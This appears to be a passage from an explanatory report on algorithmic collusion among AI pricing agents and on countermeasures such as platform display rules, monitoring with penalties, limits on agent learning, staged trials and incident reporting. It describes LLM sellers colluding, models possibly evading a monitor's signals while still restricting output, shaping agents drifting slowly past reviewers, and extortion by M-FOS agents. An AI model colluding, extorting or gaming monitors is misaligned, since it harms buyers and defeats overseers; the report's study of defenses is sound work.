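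They then tested both rules on pairs of Q-learners. The table compares the results with a market without steering. Its figures come from the 2020 working paper by Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, and the published figures may differ. Under the simple rule, every shopper saw only one product. The figures for the dynamic rule use the share of shoppers that worked best, which was 96% or 99%.

| Rule | Products | Change in price | Change in buyers' surplus |
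|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Clearly different | −7% | −7% |
| Simple | Nearly interchangeable | −8% | +35% |
| Dynamic | Clearly different | −18% | +25% |
| Dynamic | Nearly interchangeable | −15% | +75% |

The dynamic rule is promising, but its benefits depend on how the sellers learn. When the researchers varied the Q-learners' settings, the rule helped buyers in 68% of the combinations if products were clearly different and in 80% if they were similar. Its benefits dropped sharply when every shopper saw only one product, probably because a hidden seller earns nothing at any price and so can't learn which prices are better. When the sellers' algorithms kept track of which seller held the display, the best gain for clearly different products rose from 25% to 50%. A platform that adopts such a rule should therefore tell sellers how it works.

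A platform can also learn its display rule. In *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022, updated October 2026), Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues trained a simulated platform against Q-learning sellers whose costs it couldn't see. The platform is itself a shaping agent, because its training accounts for how sellers will learn in response. On average, the learned rules gave buyers 8.4% more surplus than the best fixed price cap, and the best learned rules gave them 17% more. A simple handmade rule gave them 14% more. It hid sellers charging more than the current lowest price, but kept the cut-off between 1.31 and 1.55. Gerstgrasser and colleagues warn that a rule tuned in a simulator may fail if real sellers respond differently, and that it can reduce sellers' profits or shut some out.

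The platform may not want lower prices. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, a 2026 experimental study, notes that a monopoly platform paid by commission has a direct incentive to keep prices high. In Johnson and colleagues' simulations, both rules reduced revenue per shopper, so a platform that takes a share of revenue would gain only if low prices attracted more shoppers. To break even under the dynamic rule, the platform would need about 0.3% more shoppers for each 1% rise in buyers' surplus if products were similar, but 2% more if they were clearly different.

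Johnson and colleagues don't argue that governments should force platforms to adopt these rules. *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition* (2023) notes that outsiders often can't see how a platform's recommender system works, so a regulator that required the rules would have trouble checking compliance. Coordination between sellers also doesn't always hurt buyers. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) found that where searching takes shoppers a lot of time or effort, sellers using learning algorithms can coordinate on lower advertising bids, which reduces their costs and can bring prices below the competitive level.

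### Published rules with monitoring and penalties

A platform could instead let sellers set prices freely and penalise signs of collusion. In January 2026, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested this in a simulated market with two companies and two products. Language models chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. In this market, companies collude mostly by dividing the products so that each company dominates one.

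The experiment compared three conditions. In the first, the models had no rules against collusion. In the second, their prompts banned it. In the third, a monitoring program checked public data on output and market shares against fixed thresholds, and a second program applied penalties from a published list. The penalties began with a warning and rose to fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Repeated violations could lead to suspension. A company could earn credits towards a lower fine by keeping the market competitive for two rounds. Every prompt showed each company's current status.

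Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each paired with itself and with the other two. They ran each condition 90 times and scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion).

| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
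| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Penalties lowered the average score in all six pairings, and lower scores are better. Two copies of GPT-5 Mini scored worse with the written ban (3.60) than without any rules (2.93).

The reasoning behind the penalties is that collusion stops paying if

p × S ≥ the extra profit from colluding in a round,

where p is the chance that the monitor catches it and S is the resulting loss. In the two-seller example, colluding earns each seller an extra 50 a round. If the monitor catches it a quarter of the time, the penalty must cost at least 200.

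The threat of penalties rarely worked on its own. The system took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The scores may also overstate the benefit, because the monitor penalised the same kinds of concentration and specialisation that the researchers used to measure collusion. The models could have learned to avoid those signs while still restricting output. The companies' total profit was 16% lower than without rules, which suggests some real change, but the fines account for part of the drop. The researchers acknowledge that companies might game fixed thresholds, and that they tested only two companies at a time.

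Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found a similar difference between warnings and penalties among sellers that set prices. Garra repeated Fish and colleagues' experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Under the prompt wording that had produced the highest prices, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price. Adding a warning to the prompt reduced prices but left some above the competitive price. Subtracting expected damages from the sellers' profits brought prices close to the competitive price. These damages grew with the overcharge. They were based on the economist Harrington's theory that such damages lower the price a cartel settles on, while a fixed fine doesn't change it.

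Adding a third seller that set prices at random worked best, and pushed prices below that market's competitive level. These are preliminary results from one inexpensive model that colluded less than GPT-4 had. Each remedy would also be harder to apply in practice. A regulator would have to estimate the competitive price before it could calculate damages, and someone would have to pay for a seller that prices at random. But new competitors do sometimes break up coordination. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites the French mobile market, where three operators had avoided launching low-cost brands until a fourth entered in 2012.

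A marketplace could write penalties into its terms and deduct them from sellers' payments. A public regulator would usually need new powers, because current law mostly doesn't cover prices that separate agents learned on their own. Idowu and colleagues add that it is hard to establish which agent caused a collusive outcome, that harsh penalties may discourage useful cooperation, and that a developer could escape a penalty by slightly changing a model and relaunching it under a new name.

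If penalties applied to an agent's owner instead of the model, the owner could not escape them by relaunching the agent. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes this in a system where agents vote on public rules, software enforces the rules, and penalties reach the person responsible for each agent. Voting is risky in a market, however, because sellers' agents could vote for rules that benefit sellers at buyers' expense. Governments have also begun work on common standards. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) cites an AI agent standards initiative from NIST, the US standards agency, and a governance framework for AI agents from Singapore.

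### Limiting what an agent learns

A company can also protect its agent by restricting how it learns. The strictest option is to freeze the agent, so that neither its weights nor its stored notes change between releases and no co-player can have a lasting effect on it. But a frozen agent can still give in to extortion within a session, as Weis and colleagues' model did, and it gives an adversary a fixed target. Freezing a seller that has already learned to collude would also preserve the high price.

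A frozen agent stops adapting to ordinary changes. If the unit cost in the two-seller example rose from 4 to 8, a seller frozen at a price of 7 would lose 1 on every sale until someone intervened.

Reviewing updates is less restrictive. The agent keeps collecting experience, but nothing it learns takes effect until a person or a set of tests approves it. A co-player trying to steer the agent must wait longer to benefit, seven times as long if updates are weekly instead of daily, which may deter only impatient companies. Reviewers could also miss slow changes. ShapeLLM's shaping agent reduced its cooperation gradually, so each update to its victim could have looked harmless on its own. Comparing each update with the original release as well as the previous version would make such drift easier to see.

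A third option is to cap how much of the training data comes from any one co-player. A cap can make steering unprofitable, as it was for the shaping agent that played in only one of its co-player's 16 games. But the cap would discourage helpful teaching just as much, and a manipulator could get around it by using several accounts. In a market with two or three sellers, a strict cap would also discard most of the useful data.

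Removing all data about rivals lowered prices in Bichler and colleagues' tests but could raise them in a market like the one Wu and Zeevi studied. A company or regulator would therefore have to test such a filter on the particular agent and market.

Logs and rollback, which Anthropic already offers for agents' stored memory, help after something has gone wrong. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues built a system that links every penalty to the evidence and published rule behind it, in a log that nobody can edit. A similar log of an agent's updates would let an investigator see what the agent learned from and who approved each update.

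Rolling back an agent's weights to an older copy erases everything useful the agent has learned since. It also doesn't change what rivals learned in the meantime. A seller restored to a version that priced competitively could face a rival that still punishes price cuts, and might learn to collude again.

Companies can adopt all these limits themselves, and they have good reason to if their own agents could be exploited. They have much less reason to if their agents have learned to keep prices high, because the companies then profit at their customers' expense. A government can sometimes impose such limits, as in the RealPage settlement, which restricts training data.

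### Trials with small stakes

In a staged trial, a new agent would at first deal with only a few co-players and have a low limit on what it could spend or lose. These limits would rise if it performed well. If a purchasing agent may risk at most $500 with each of ten suppliers, the trial can't cost its owner more than $5,000. Idowu and colleagues suggest similar restrictions for agents caught colluding, including separate test markets and probationary groups. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) proposes an enclosed market built for AI agents, partly because such markets could become more complex than today's and need rules to prevent severe failures.

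A low-stakes trial protects the owner but may miss the behaviour it is meant to find. A manipulator that knew the stakes were limited could behave well until the limits rose, much as Dezfouli and colleagues' selfish system won people's trust before exploiting it. The owner would therefore need to raise the limits in small steps and keep watching afterwards.

A short trial can also end before collusion develops. A spending limit does little to protect buyers either, since two sellers can overcharge on small orders as easily as on large ones. A trial of pricing agents would have to measure what customers pay, and a marketplace or regulator would be better placed to run it than the sellers.

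### Reporting incidents

If someone reported cases of agents exploiting one another or colluding, other companies could learn from them. A useful report would include the agent's version, its stored notes, its recent updates and a record of its interactions with the other agents involved. Without these details, it would be hard to find the cause. *Virtual Agent Economies* lists seven possible sources of fault, including the underlying model, bad input data, a malicious user, hacking by another agent and problems that arise only when agents interact.

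Companies have a reason to stay quiet about collusion, so competition authorities offer immunity to the first cartel member that confesses. Idowu and colleagues give the example of the truck maker MAN, which avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel. They propose a version for AI agents, in which the first agent to abandon a collusive pattern and hand over its logs escapes punishment. They also suggest dedicated whistleblower agents.

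Offering immunity for confessing to collusion works less well if nobody knows the agents are colluding. The owners of two Q-learners, for example, may see only good profits. An agent rewarded for reporting collusion might also make false accusations, so someone would have to check its evidence.

Publishing every report in detail could make collusion easier, because sellers would learn more about how their rivals set prices. Idowu and colleagues describe a case in which container shipping companies signalled future price rises through public announcements until the European Commission made them stop. Sending reports confidentially to a regulator and publishing only a summary that leaves out current prices would reduce this risk.

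### What the developers of M-FOS proposed

The Cooperative AI Foundation article on M-FOS recommends treating weaknesses in learning algorithms like security flaws in software. Researchers would look for ways to exploit the algorithms and disclose what they found, so that developers could respond before anyone used those exploits in practice. The article also argues that releasing M-FOS would do more good than harm.

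A software company can often fix a security flaw with a small update, but exponential weights is exploitable because of how it learns, so fixing it may require replacing the algorithm. Many companies may use it, and some will be slow to switch. Researchers could limit the harm by warning affected developers privately, as security researchers often do, and publishing the full method of exploiting the algorithm only after the developers have had time to respond.

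The article proposes letting agents report extortion to a trusted body. That body would need records from both sides, since a company might accuse a rival that was merely bargaining hard. It would also need some power over the accused. A marketplace could suspend sellers, but an outside organisation would need legal authority.

The most ambitious suggestion is to encourage wider use of M-FOS. The article argues that extortion normally limits its own spread because extorters defect against one another, and it cites an estimate that they would level off at about 40% of a human population. It predicts that M-FOS agents would not extort one another, and suggests that the method could become an industry standard if their cooperation proves stable.

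Without a shared reward, early adopters could extort everyone who had not yet switched, including companies that couldn't afford the computing power. The article notes that M-FOS needs many practice episodes, which would be dangerous for something like a self-driving car.

If the agents were sellers, the method would harm buyers most when it worked as intended, because every seller would then charge the high price.
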